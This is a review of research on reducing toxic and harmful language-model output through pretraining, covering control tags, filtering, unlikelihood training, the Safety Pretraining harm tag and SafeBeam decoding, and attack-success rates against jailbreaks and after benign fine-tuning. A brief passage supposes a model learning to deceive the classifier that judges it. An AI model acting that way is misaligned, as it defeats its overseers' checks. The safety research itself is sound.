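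Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method against toxic prompts in Korbak and colleagues' experiment. The worst prompt the search found for it was the single letter "B", with an average score of 0.008. It did equally well on a fixed set of difficult prompts, so the low score was not due to the search missing worse prompts. But the method left the model with very low accuracy on LAMBADA and lowered its GLUE score by more than three points. At a threshold of 0.00078, it must have penalised the wording of many harmless sentences.

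A more selective penalty does less damage. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) took the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo near the end of its pretraining and trained it on 4 billion more tokens. About 5% of these came from toxic Reddit documents. They applied the unlikelihood penalty only to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99, because penalising less certain cases made the model worse. This model wrote much less toxic text than one trained normally on the same documents, and simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from its activations. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was unchanged on general text but rose from 17.4 to 17.9 on harmless Reddit text.

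Wang and colleagues also tried leaving toxic sentences in the context while skipping them in the loss, as Rathi and Radford later did with medical tokens. This version had the same benefits and did not make the model worse on harmless Reddit text. It would have been a strong alternative to compare with the tags in the 2023 experiment, which filtered out whole documents but tagged single sentences. Wang and colleagues object that control tokens still teach a model to write toxic text, but they did not compare their method with tags, so it is unclear which works better.

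Another kind of reward has done better than the two reward-weighted methods of 2023, which could only change how much a model learned from each existing sentence. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), researchers continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model and used a larger model to judge possible continuations. Favouring the better ones improved both safety and quality.

### Tags in the last half or the last tenth of training

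Tagging a whole corpus and pretraining on it is expensive, so a developer might prefer to pretrain as usual and add the tags near the end. Korbak and colleagues tested this by switching the ordinary model to tagged text after 50% and after 90% of its training, for the rest of the run.

The models trained with tags only in the last half or last tenth of training were clearly more toxic than the model with tags throughout, and the last-tenth model was the most toxic. When the tags instead marked sentences containing personal data, such as names and addresses, the models' output had 0.0013 such details per character with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the last half, and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. The model with tags throughout was also more robust to adversarial prompts than the last-tenth model, and usually more robust than the last-half model.

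Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to teach a model the wanted behavior from the start than to let it learn unwanted behavior and then try to undo it. They point to evidence that language models are slow to forget their training data, and that larger models are slower still. If slow forgetting is the reason late correction works less well, it should become even less effective as models grow.

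The scores are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear, because a model that gets its tags later also gets fewer of them. The researchers link the result to the amount of feedback a model receives. The shortest run was also at a disadvantage because adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary temporarily made its output worse, and recovery took about 100 million tokens, nearly a third of that run.

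In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing separately from quantity, though with a different kind of addition to the text. They used a language model to write short first-person reflections based on a list of values, and inserted them in about 10% of the pretraining documents, including every document that a classifier rated as harmful. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Another was trained on them only in the final stage, but on the same tokens overall. After identical post-training, the model trained on reflections throughout followed the listed values more closely and chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often. In 1.7-billion-parameter models, the advantage was only about 4 points.

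The late model was better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model carry out requests it should refuse. Starting early helped with the choices a model makes, but refusal benefited more from recent training. It is hard to say whether avoiding toxic language is more like making those choices or more like refusing. A model can write an insult without being asked, which suggests a general tendency, but the most worrying failures occur when someone provokes the model.

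*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports that, with ordinary sampling, its 1.7-billion-parameter models were often safest when harm tags and other safety data were introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Those models had trained only on safe text until then, whereas Korbak and colleagues' late-tagged models had already trained on untagged toxic text for half or more of their training. This difference would explain the apparent conflict between the two results if the damage comes from learning toxic text without tags and a delay is harmless as long as the early text is clean.

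### From small models to larger ones

The 2023 experiment was small even for its time, and later researchers have mostly repeated parts of it. The best evidence that toxicity tags work in a large model comes from Google's PaLM 2. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, tagging only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining documents drastically reduced toxicity. The review also found little research on how the method scales with model size, the complexity of the preference or the amount of feedback. Prabhumoye and colleagues varied the idea by writing the tag as a sentence, and safety-pretraining recipes did so with harm tags, but neither repeated the comparison with all four alternatives at a larger scale.

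In *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dearnaley expects the method to carry over to larger models and to more abstract behavior, such as deceit and the pursuit of power. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) He reasons that a classifier used to tag a corpus only needs to recognise deceit in text that people have already written, and those people cannot adapt to the classifier. Judging a model's own output during training is harder, because the model may learn to deceive in ways that the classifier misses.

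Dearnaley also suggests that developers could monitor the banned token's probability before setting it to zero, as a warning of how close the model is to switching into the unwanted behavior. SafeBeam later used the probability of a harm tag in a similar way.

The argument is weakest in moving from toxicity to deceit. Detoxify can judge most insults from a single sentence, but a lie may look exactly like a true statement, and recognizing it requires facts from outside the text. The code style results are a mild warning, because a correct label there could depend on earlier text, and filtering did better on that task. Dearnaley also notes that developers would have to name the unwanted behaviors in advance, that skilled attackers could probably still find prompts that fool the model, and that every change to the tags would require new pretraining. He doubts that the approach would fully extend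 to systems much more intelligent than people, which might invent kinds of bad behavior that no human text contains.

Castillo and colleagues have reduced the first of these difficulties. Their 844 features cover a wide range of meanings, so a developer can describe a new target in terms of existing features instead of pretraining again. But they estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass through the data would take about half as much computation as pretraining. Korbak and colleagues expected labelling to take little computation because the classifier can be much smaller than the model. That is plausible for toxicity, where a classifier with about 124 million parameters was enough, but a reliable classifier for deceit might have to be nearly as capable as the model it helps to train.

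A commenter on Dearnaley's post objected that a model that can write only good text might be unable to explain why something is bad or to warn anyone about it. Dearnaley replied that the classifier should tag examples of bad behavior but not discussion of it. The same problem arises with toxicity, and the threshold of 0.00056 doesn't make that distinction. A sentence reporting that a politician used a slur would almost certainly get the bad token, as would much ordinary writing about crime, war or abuse. The model therefore gets little training in discussing these subjects after the good token, and neither GLUE nor an average toxicity score would detect this weakness.

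## Does a written label work better than a score?

Prabhumoye and colleagues tested tags made of ordinary text in the same year that Korbak and colleagues tested special tokens. Each tag was either a number ("toxicity: 0.1") or a written label ("This is a non-toxic post"). They trained models with 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters, the largest nearly 70 times the size of Korbak's. They also trained a filtered model at every size, which makes their experiment the most direct comparison of tagging with filtering for toxicity.

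### Assigning the tags

The researchers scored each 2,000-token sample separately with Perspective API, because a whole document's score can be a poor guide to the toxicity of a single training example. In a check of ten documents, one scored 0.09 as a whole, but its 2,000-character pieces averaged 0.21 and its 5,000-character pieces averaged 0.24.

Samples that scored at least 0.5 could get the toxic tag, and those that scored below 0.1 could get the non-toxic one. The numeric tag had only the values 0.5 and 0.1, so a sample with a score of 0.8 still got 0.5. For the written label, the algorithm picked at random from several wordings. The wordings for clean text were "This is a non-toxic post. Post:" and two instructions, one to complete the prompt in a non-toxic manner and the other to complete the text in a respectable manner.

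| Toxicity score | Share of corpus | Share given the numeric tag | Share given the written label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 4.14% | 3.73% | 3.73% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 61.27% | none | none |
| Below 0.1 | 34.59% | 17.3% | 31.13% |

Prabhumoye and colleagues deliberately left some of the samples that qualified for a tag untagged. The algorithm tagged 90% of the toxic samples. It tagged 90% of the clean ones when the tag was a written label and 50% when it was a score. The researchers wanted the models to train on some untagged text of both kinds, so that what they learned would carry over to prompts without tags. As a result, one toxic sample in ten, about 0.4% of the corpus, has no tag.

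The wide gap between the two thresholds should also keep small scoring errors from giving a sample the opposite tag. The toxic tag precedes only text that the classifier rates as toxic by the usual cutoff, whereas Korbak and colleagues' bad token mostly marked harmless sentences. A model can therefore learn from the toxic tag what toxic text is like.

For the filtered models, an equal number of non-toxic samples replaced the 4.14% of samples that scored 0.5 or more. All models of a given size therefore trained on the same amount of text, which removes one of the usual disadvantages of filtering, having less text to train on.

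### Toxicity with and without the tag in the prompt

The researchers ran the full RealToxicityPrompts test on every model. They tested each tagged model twice, once on the prompts alone and once with the non-toxic tag before each prompt. The table gives the toxicity probability of the ordinary model and the percentage by which each method lowered it.

| Parameters | Training samples | Ordinary model | Filtering | Number, bare prompt | Written label, bare prompt | Number in prompt | Written label in prompt |
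|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357M | 96M | 0.36 | −18.5% | −13.2% | −6.8% | −49.8% | −59.3% |
| 357M | 150M | 0.35 | −16.0% | −11.0% | −5.4% | −51.2% | −59.7% |
| 1.3B | 96M | 0.37 | −18.8% | −10.7% | −9.7% | −58.1% | −62.7% |
| 1.3B | 150M | 0.37 | −16.5% | −9.1% | −9.2% | −57.4% | −63.5% |
| 8.3B | 150M | 0.35 | −19.6% | – | −13.4% | – | −69.5% |

With the tag in the prompt, the written label lowered toxicity probability by an average of 61% over the four smaller configurations, compared with 54% for the numeric score and 17% for filtering. Without a tag in the prompt, filtering did better than either kind of tagging in every configuration, and the score averaged an 11% reduction compared with 8% for the written label. A developer who can put the tag in front of every prompt, out of the user's sight, would therefore prefer the tagged model. A developer who releases a base model for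 others to prompt as they like would get less toxic output from the filtered one.

The written label's effect grew with model size. Among models trained on 150 million samples, it lowered toxicity probability to 0.14 at 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and to 0.11 at 8.3 billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that larger models respond less to a tag.

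Expected maximum toxicity fell much less, by 29% with the written label in the prompt and 8% with filtering. The ordinary models averaged 0.43 or 0.44, a little below the 0.5 at which a continuation counts as toxic. For many prompts, the most toxic continuation probably scored close to that threshold, so a moderate fall in scores was enough to bring a large share of them below it. The 61% figure is correct but makes the change in the text sound larger than it was.

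Neither tagging nor filtering measurably harmed general ability. On five benchmarks of reading and common-sense reasoning, the 8.3-billion-parameter models averaged 64.9% with ordinary training, 64.8% with filtering and 65.3% with the written label. However, the researchers ran these benchmarks without the tag in the prompt, whereas they measured the low toxicity with it. The only test of ability with the tag in the prompt was E2E, in which a model writes short descriptions from structured data. The tag increased overlap with the reference texts by at most 2% on average.

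Prabhumoye and colleagues also compare the written label with earlier methods. DExperts, which adjusts each next-token choice using one model trained on non-toxic text and another trained on toxic text, lowered toxicity probability by 69.5% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, against 63.5% for the written label. It also lowered benchmark accuracy by 15%, against 1.3%. These accuracy losses aren't directly comparable, because DExperts was steering the model during the accuracy tests, while the model trained with written labels was tested without its tags. SGEAT, which fine-tunes a finished model on non-toxic text generated by a language model, is a closer comparison because it changes the weights and needs nothing in the prompt. At 357 million parameters, it reduced toxicity probability by 38% and accuracy by 1.4%. The written label reduced toxicity probability by about 60% with its tag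 in the prompt, but by only 5% without it.

### The wording or the amount?

The headline average is higher for the sentence (61%) than for the score (54%), but the sentence was added to nearly twice as many clean samples. Prabhumoye and colleagues also trained models with other shares of clean samples labeled, which allows a fairer comparison. For models with 357 million parameters trained on 96 million samples, toxicity probability with the tag in the prompt fell as follows.

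| Clean samples tagged | Share of corpus | Number | Written label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 3.8% | −43.5% | −36.8% |
| 50% | 17.3% | −49.8% | −54.6% |
| 90% | 31.1% | −59.9% | −59.3% |

Neither tag is reliably better when both are applied to the same share of text. At a 50% share, the number averages 54% and the written label 56% across all four smaller configurations. Most of the written label's apparent advantage therefore came from putting it on more text.

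The researchers might have used the larger share, 90%, for the score too if they had cared only about toxicity. They chose 50% because that version had the best average across all their measures. Much of the 90% version's lower average came from the bias-detection tests, where it scored 47.6 and the 50% version scored 50.1. Guessing would score 50 on those tests, so this difference was a weak reason to prefer one model over the other.

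Tagging more of the clean text made the written label work better in every configuration, though the larger models needed less of it. At 1.3 billion parameters and 96 million samples, tagging 90% of clean samples instead of 11% raised the reduction only from 60% to 63%. At 357 million parameters and 150 million samples, the same change raised the reduction from 27% to 60%. With 11% of clean samples tagged, the 357-million-parameter model did nine percentage points worse after 150 million samples than after 96 million, although it had seen more tagged text. This unexpected drop is a reason to distrust small differences in these results.

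The experiment doesn't show whether a tag needs to have a meaning, because both tags contained words that also occur elsewhere in the corpus. Replacing the written label with a random string like those Gao and colleagues used would have tested this for toxicity. If the random string worked equally well, the choice between a token, a number and a sentence would be a matter of convenience.

One version of the number did fail. The researchers replaced the two fixed values with the exact scores, to two decimal places, and report that toxicity probability then fell by only 7%, against 36% for the fixed values. (Their appendix gives 49.8% for what appears to be the same fixed-value model. On either figure the exact scores did far worse.)

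Exact scores spread the evidence across many tags, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Clean text gets ten tags, from 0.00 to 0.09, instead of one, and toxic text gets about fifty. Some of these distinctions are also meaningless, because merely cutting a document differently can move its score from one tag to another. Still, each of the ten clean scores would have preceded more than a million samples on average. In the 11% version of the written label, each of the three wordings preceded about as many, and that version lowered toxicity probability by 37%.

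The poor result may instead be due to the number in the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues do not report which number they used with the exact-score model. If they kept "toxicity: 0.1", almost no training sample had been tagged with that value, because clean samples scored below 0.1 and those just above it got no tag. The 7% would fit this explanation, since it is about what the tagged models achieved on bare prompts.

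Exact scores can apparently steer a model when the prompt asks for the lowest one. Li and colleagues tried both tags as baselines for their work on 4chan data. They describe the numeric tag as the actual score from Perspective API, and they put "toxicity: 0" in the prompt. With that tag, their model had an average toxicity score of 22 out of 100 on ToxiGen prompts, compared with 41 for a model trained on clean text without tags.

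Fine distinctions have helped for a different purpose, which is making training more efficient. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that putting fine-grained information before documents, such as a detailed quality score, let a model reach with 60 billion training tokens the performance that ordinary training reached with 100 billion. Coarse categories made no noticeable difference. A detailed score gives more information about the coming text and so helps a model learn to predict it. Steering away from toxicity is simpler, because it only requires that the model has often seen the user's chosen tag in front of clean text, and two fixed values guarantee this.

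### Recognising offensive text

Exposure to toxic text should help a model judge other people's writing, and Prabhumoye and colleagues expected filtering to weaken this ability. To test this, they gave each model 32 labelled posts and then asked it about new ones. The four tasks were to say whether a post was offensive, was an intentional insult, was lewd, or would offend a group. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the percentage chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive post above a randomly chosen negative one.

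Filtering did not weaken the models' ability to detect bias. Across the four smaller configurations, the filtered models scored 2.5% higher than the ordinary ones, and the models with the written label scored 1.3% higher. The researchers also tried a cruder kind of filtering, in which they deleted every document with a toxicity score above 0.5 (2.5% of the total) and did not replace them. The resulting model, with 357 million parameters, did 8% worse at detecting bias than an ordinary model trained on the unfiltered documents, and its toxicity probability was only 4.6% lower.

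Read at face value, these figures contradict the idea that a model has to see toxic text to recognise it. The models that had lost 4.14% of their samples, all of them toxic, got better at the task, and the one that lost fewer toxic documents got worse. Nor is the missing volume a convincing reason for the loss, since 2.5% less text should barely affect anything. (On the reasoning benchmarks, that model lost only 1%.)

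More likely, the test measures very little in models this small. The ordinary models with 357 million parameters scored 50.0 and 50.6, which is about what guessing would score. If the baseline for whole-document filtering was similar, an 8% loss means a score of about 46, and forgetting what an insult is would not make a model score worse than guessing.

The test came from an earlier study, *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases* (Prabhumoye, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2021), which gave the same four tasks to ordinary models of several sizes. Its results show how unstable the scores are. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 53 with randomly chosen examples in the prompt and 62 with examples that resembled the post in question. Checking posts for words from a list of profanities averaged nearly 58, better than any of the 357-million- and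 1.3-billion-parameter models scored in 2023, whether their training data was filtered, tagged or neither. Average gains of one or two per cent are too small to be meaningful when the choice of examples alone can change the average by nine points.

Only the largest models did well enough for the scores to be informative. At 8.3 billion parameters, the ordinary model scored 54.7, the filtered one 61.0 and the one with the written label 61.7. The 0.7-point difference between filtering and tagging isn't evidence that either is better. The ordinary model of 2023 may also just have had a poor result, which would exaggerate both methods' gains over it. In the 2021 study, an ordinary model of the same size averaged about 59 with random examples and 64 when the researchers made sure that half the examples were positive.

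So this experiment doesn't support the claim about exposure, and it does little to refute it. It could not have tested the strong form of the claim, because the filtered models had seen plenty of rude text. About 22% of the corpus scored between 0.2 and 0.5 and stayed in, and the prompt contained labelled examples. At most, the results suggest that a model can do without the most toxic 4% if other text replaces it. Prabhumoye and colleagues propose that this is because a filtered model assigns lower probability to toxic sentences, which makes them easier to pick out.

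Better measurements, such as those of Longpre and colleagues, still suggest that some exposure to toxic text helps. Li and colleagues found that their models got steadily better at labelling ToxiGen statements as the share of 4chan posts in the training data rose. They also located the direction in each model's activations that best separated toxic from harmless text and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to it. About 6 of these were toxic words in the model trained only on clean text, compared with about 11 in the model also trained on 4chan. Exposure therefore gives a model a clearer concept of toxicity, though a model trained only on clean text still has some grasp of it. Nobody has shown that tagged exposure works better than untagged exposure.

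### Was the comparison with filtering fair?

The 61% and the 17% come from different definitions of clean text. The filter kept everything that scored below 0.5, while the non-toxic tag marked only samples below 0.1. Prompting the tagged model with the non-toxic tag therefore called for text like roughly the cleanest third of the corpus, whereas the filtered model could produce text like anything in the 96% that passed the filter.

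Prabhumoye and colleagues also tried two stricter filters at 357 million parameters, again replacing the text they removed. A cutoff of 0.4 removed 8% of the samples and lowered toxicity probability by 31%. A cutoff of 0.35 lowered it by 37%, with benchmark accuracy slightly above the ordinary model's. That reduction is twice the original filter's and closes nearly half the gap between that filter and the written label. They didn't try stricter cutoffs because clean replacements would have been hard to find. But the corpus held roughly 170 million samples and these models trained on 96 million, so a stricter test seems to have been possible.

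Welbl and colleagues' filter at 0.1, the same threshold as the non-toxic tag, lowered toxicity probability by about 48% when toxic and non-toxic prompts are weighted by their numbers, and their filter at 0.05 lowered it by about 58%. Their models were trained on a different corpus and scored by an older version of the classifier, so the comparison with the tag's 61% is only approximate. Still, the results suggest that a strict filter can reduce toxicity almost as much as a tag. The tag's main advantage would be that a developer can set a strict standard without throwing away most of the corpus.

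It is also unclear how much the toxic tag contributed. Prabhumoye and colleagues varied the share of clean samples that got a tag, but they always tagged 90% of the toxic ones. A model trained with only the non-toxic tag might have done just as well, which would mean the benefit came from marking clean text.

The experiment's larger weakness is that only the tagged models received the instruction to be non-toxic. The ordinary and filtered models received prompts without it, so part of the 61% could be an effect that the words "This is a non-toxic post" would have on any model.

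The wording of a label probably has only a weak effect on small models trained without tags. *RSA-Control* (Wang and Demberg, 2024) tested GPT-2 large, an ordinary base model, on 1,199 strongly toxic prompts. The share of toxic continuations rose from 51.9% to 58.4% when the prompts were preceded by a statement that the following sentences contained "polite, respectful, peaceful and clean language". The model had not been trained to connect such statements with the text that followed, and perhaps had seen them mostly in discussions of bad language. Gao and colleagues used web addresses to make the kind of comparison that the NVIDIA experiment lacks. They put Wikipedia's address before the output of an ordinary model and of one trained with addresses. Both became less toxic, but the model trained with addresses improved more. Some of a tag's benefit can thus come from its wording, and training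 can add to it.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing a filtered model with a written instruction. They asked a model trained only on C4, which is already filtered, to keep its output respectful and free from toxic content. They gave the same instruction to a model whose training data was 10% untagged 4chan text. The table shows average toxicity scores out of 100 and loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

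| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 31.2 | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, with instruction | 31.0 | 32.1 | 2.62 |
| Numeric tag in prompt | 28.3 | 22.0 | 2.71 |
| Written label in prompt | 30.1 | 19.0 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan, no instruction | 46.1 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, with instruction | 24.8 | 29.1 | 2.62 |

On ToxiGen, the tagged models were far less toxic than the clean-data model with an instruction, so training with tags clearly mattered there. On RealToxicityPrompts, using the written label gave a result about one point better than the clean-data model's, which was much poorer than NVIDIA's result on the same kind of prompt. Li and colleagues do not say what text their tagged models trained on. If it was C4, it contained very little toxic text to tag, which could explain the difference.

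The instruction had a stronger effect on the model trained on untagged 4chan text than on the clean-data model in both tests, and on RealToxicityPrompts the untagged model ended up less toxic than either tagged model. It also predicted ordinary text better than the tagged models did. Li and colleagues suspect that inserting artificial strings into the corpus distorts what a model learns about language. Prabhumoye and colleagues saw no such damage on their benchmarks, but they measured it differently. If the result holds for larger models, a developer could get some of the benefit of tags by leaving toxic text in the corpus untagged and asking for clean output in plain words.

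## What does the harm tag add in safety-pretraining recipes?

The tokens, numbers and sentences used as tags in the experiments so far steer a model only when someone puts the right one in the prompt. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a tag that is not placed in the prompt. They scattered a warning token through the harmful text in their corpus, so the model learned to predict where the token occurs. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, uses these predictions.

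The tag is one part of a larger recipe, most of which replaces harmful text instead of tagging it. The recipe also targets harmful content in general, not only toxic text, and the researchers measured how often their models complied with harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud.

### The rest of the recipe

Maini and colleagues first gave each document a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). An OpenAI model scored a sample of web pages using a written rubric, and the researchers trained a small classifier on 10,000 of these examples. Each document's final score was the higher of this classifier's score and one from the language model Qwen 2.5-7B. Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but produces more false alarms.

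Under the rubric, mild profanity scores 1, a minor personal insult 2, a stereotype about a social group 3, slurs 4, and hate speech or violent threats 5. The forum reply that called drivers idiots would probably score 2. Text that isn't rude can get the same scores. Mild financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2, and a conspiracy theory scores 4.

Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 as podcast scripts, textbook chapters, conversations and other formats for middle-school students. One original was a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

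Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. Llama then turned these dialogues into moral education texts, which teach the same lesson in the style of an educational website.

This material covers harmful subjects without including the harmful text itself. A model trained on it might learn that insults hurt people but learn little about how people write insults. Tagging lets a developer keep the originals in the corpus as well.

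### A warning inside the text

Maini and colleagues named their special token "potentially unsafe content". They inserted copies of it at random positions in every harmful passage, numbering 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. A harmful passage of 200 tokens would contain about ten copies. They kept the same loss function, so the model learned to predict the special token along with the rest of the text.

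This turns the model into a detector of harmful text. Let c be the text so far. Tags appear at about 5% of positions in harmful text and at none in safe text, so the best possible prediction is

p(tag | c) = 0.05 × p(harmful | c)

A tag probability of 4% therefore corresponds to an 80% chance that the text is harmful. The estimate needs no extra computation, because the model already outputs a probability for every item in its vocabulary, including the tag. A model trained with a tag in front of each document can also classify text, through Bayes' rule, but it must compute the probability of the whole text once for each tag.

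Korbak and colleagues' model also learned to predict its good and bad tokens, but it had to do so before each sentence began. The harm tag can appear mid-sentence, directly after the word that makes the sentence harmful.

The same arithmetic implies a weakness, because a model that matched the training statistics exactly would give the tag a lower and lower probability as an untagged harmful answer went on. If each position has a 5% chance of getting a tag, a 50-token harmful passage has only an 8% chance of containing none, and a 100-token one has a 0.6% chance. A long stretch without tags is therefore strong evidence that the text is safe, and users' prompts add to that stretch because they contain no tags.

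This makes the tag's probability a poor absolute measure of harm in long outputs. The probability is still useful for comparing continuations of the same length, because the missing tags lower the odds of harm by the same factor in each.

Inserting fewer tags would reduce this problem but would give the model fewer examples to learn from. Maini and colleagues tried rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and models trained with 5% carried out the fewest harmful requests. The researchers also put the tag in some harmful completions in the instruction-tuning data so the model would not forget it during post-training.

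### SafeBeam step by step

In ordinary sampling, a program picks each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Beam search instead keeps several partial continuations, or beams, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and retains the likeliest results. SafeBeam adds a check of the harm tag. With k beams and N possible next tokens for each, every step goes as follows:

1. Extend each beam with its N most likely next tokens, which gives k × N candidates.
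2. Run the model on each candidate and read off the probability that the next token is the harm tag.
3. Drop the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the k likeliest of the remaining candidates as the new beams.

When the text is long enough, SafeBeam returns the likeliest beam.

Suppose SafeBeam keeps one beam and considers four next words for the prompt "Anyone who takes the ring road at five is". The numbers are invented.

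| Next word | Likelihood | Harm-tag probability | What SafeBeam does |
|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.30 | 0.030 | Drops it in step 3 |
| mad | 0.20 | 0.012 | Drops it in step 3 |
| stuck | 0.15 | 0.001 | Keeps it |
| late | 0.10 | 0.002 | Drops it in step 4 |

Ordinary beam search would choose "stupid", the most likely word. SafeBeam first drops "stupid" and "mad" because they have the highest tag probabilities, then chooses "stuck" because it is more likely than "late".

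SafeBeam only compares candidates with each other and has no fixed limit for the tag's probability, so step 3 would have kept two of the four words even if all of them had been insults. If all had been harmless, it would still have dropped two, perhaps including the best one.

The method therefore works only if some of the likely continuations are harmless. The refusal dialogues may help because they show polite refusals after harmful requests, presumably without tags, since the text as a whole is safe. After a harmful request, a model trained on them should assign a fairly high probability to a refusal and a low probability to the tag within it.

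Maini and colleagues call the check lightweight, but it needs much more computation than sampling. Sampling runs the model once for each token of output, and an ordinary beam search runs it k times. SafeBeam runs it k × N times, because it has to look one token beyond every candidate. (The same run also gives the probabilities for the next step, so the surviving beams don't need a second one.)

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used ten beams and outputs of 256 tokens. N must be at least 2, or dropping half the candidates would leave fewer than ten beams. A full output would therefore take at least 5,120 model runs (20 per token), compared with 256 for sampling. With N = 10, it would take 25,600. The runs within a step can happen in parallel, so the delay for the user grows less than the computation. A developer could also check only the 20 most likely candidates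 at each step, which would take about twice as much computation as an ordinary beam search with ten beams.

### Compliance with harmful requests

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code discussions, mathematics and synthetic text. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, at three stages. They tested the base models on harmful requests reworded as unfinished text. After instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, they tested the models on four standard sets of harmful requests. They repeated these tests after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

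| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

After instruction tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so ordinary pretraining seemed to be enough. Further training on a small amount of mathematics then undid most of this. Maini and colleagues describe the increase in harmful responses from the safety-pretrained models as marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.7% to 23.0%. But their models were still much safer than the ordinarily pretrained one.

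Each model's final rate was 72% to 88% of its base-model rate. This comparison is rough because the prompts differed between the two stages, but it fits the researchers' view that post-training covers up what a model learned in pretraining without removing it. Fine-tuning on mathematics is also a mild test, since someone trying to remove the safety behavior would choose more effective data.

These rates measure how often the model produced the harmful behavior a request asked for, not how often it used toxic language. A classifier from the HarmBench test counted an attack as successful only if the output was a clear and substantial example of that behavior. Discussing the behavior doesn't count, and neither do vague or very short answers. A polite, complete guide to writing fraudulent emails would therefore count as a success, but a refusal full of insults would not. The two measures overlap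 when the request is for abusive text, but attack success is weak evidence of how often a model is rude without being asked.

### Safe text alone made the model less safe

Maini and colleagues built up the recipe in steps to find out which parts mattered, and measured attack success after benign fine-tuning. The table also gives the average score on nine knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, where the researchers report it.

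| Pretraining corpus | Attack success rate | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | – |
| With moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With tags and SafeBeam added | about 8% | – |

(The 20.0% comes from the researchers' text. Their chart shows 23.0% for the same step.)

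The model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests than the model trained on raw text. General ability can't explain the difference, because the two models had almost the same benchmark average. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen harmful patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiments support this explanation, because models trained on data that included toxic posts were easier to detoxify.

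The filter in this experiment was much stricter than one that removes only toxic documents. Text with a "damn" in it can't score 0, and even casual mentions of stressful topics can get 1 point. The filter may have removed so much ordinary writing about conflict, crime and sex that the model had trouble connecting the refusals in post-training with the requests that called for them. A filter that removed only abuse might not have this effect. The difference is only five percentage points and would be more convincing if the researchers had repeated both pretraining runs.

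Adding rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons roughly halved the safe-only model's attack success rate without any tags. A developer can therefore provide some of the benefit of exposure through text *about* harmful behavior. The refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by at most 5.1 points, and by only 2.1 if the chart's figure is correct.

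### The tag or the decoding method?

After benign fine-tuning, the full recipe with SafeBeam had an attack success rate 30.5 points below that of ordinary pretraining. About half of this reduction (14.7 points) appeared only with SafeBeam. The other 15.8 points came from pretraining, and it is unclear whether the tags contributed.

The figure of 23.0% appears twice, as the result for safety pretraining without SafeBeam and as the chart's result for the corpus with moral education, the last step before tags. Both figures may come from the same untagged model, in which case Maini and colleagues did not measure what the tags do under ordinary decoding. If the first figure comes from a tagged model instead, the tags made no difference under ordinary decoding compared with the chart's 23.0%, or made the model slightly worse compared with the 20.0% in the text. Either way, these results provide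 no evidence that the tag makes output safer unless a decoding method uses it.

None of the reported runs tested tags alone on raw text. Even the comparison of tag rates used models that also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. A run that added only tags to the raw corpus would have shown how much marking harmful text helps by itself. Korbak et al. and Prabhumoye et al. tried to answer that question for toxicity.

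The 14.7 points don't isolate the tag's effect either, because SafeBeam both searches for likely text and drops candidates with a high tag probability, while sampling does neither. In small models, searching for likely text often produces bland or repetitive output, which the HarmBench judge might not count as a successful attack. An ordinary beam search would have been a better comparison than sampling.

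Adding the tags probably changed the training data too. The corpus of rewritten and safe text left out the harmful originals, but the tagged corpus has to include them because they are the text being tagged. The tagged model was therefore trained on more harmful text, and a fair test would compare it with a model trained on the same originals without tags. These extra runs would take a lot of compute. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, each pretraining run of this size used 32 Nvidia H100 processors for six or seven days.

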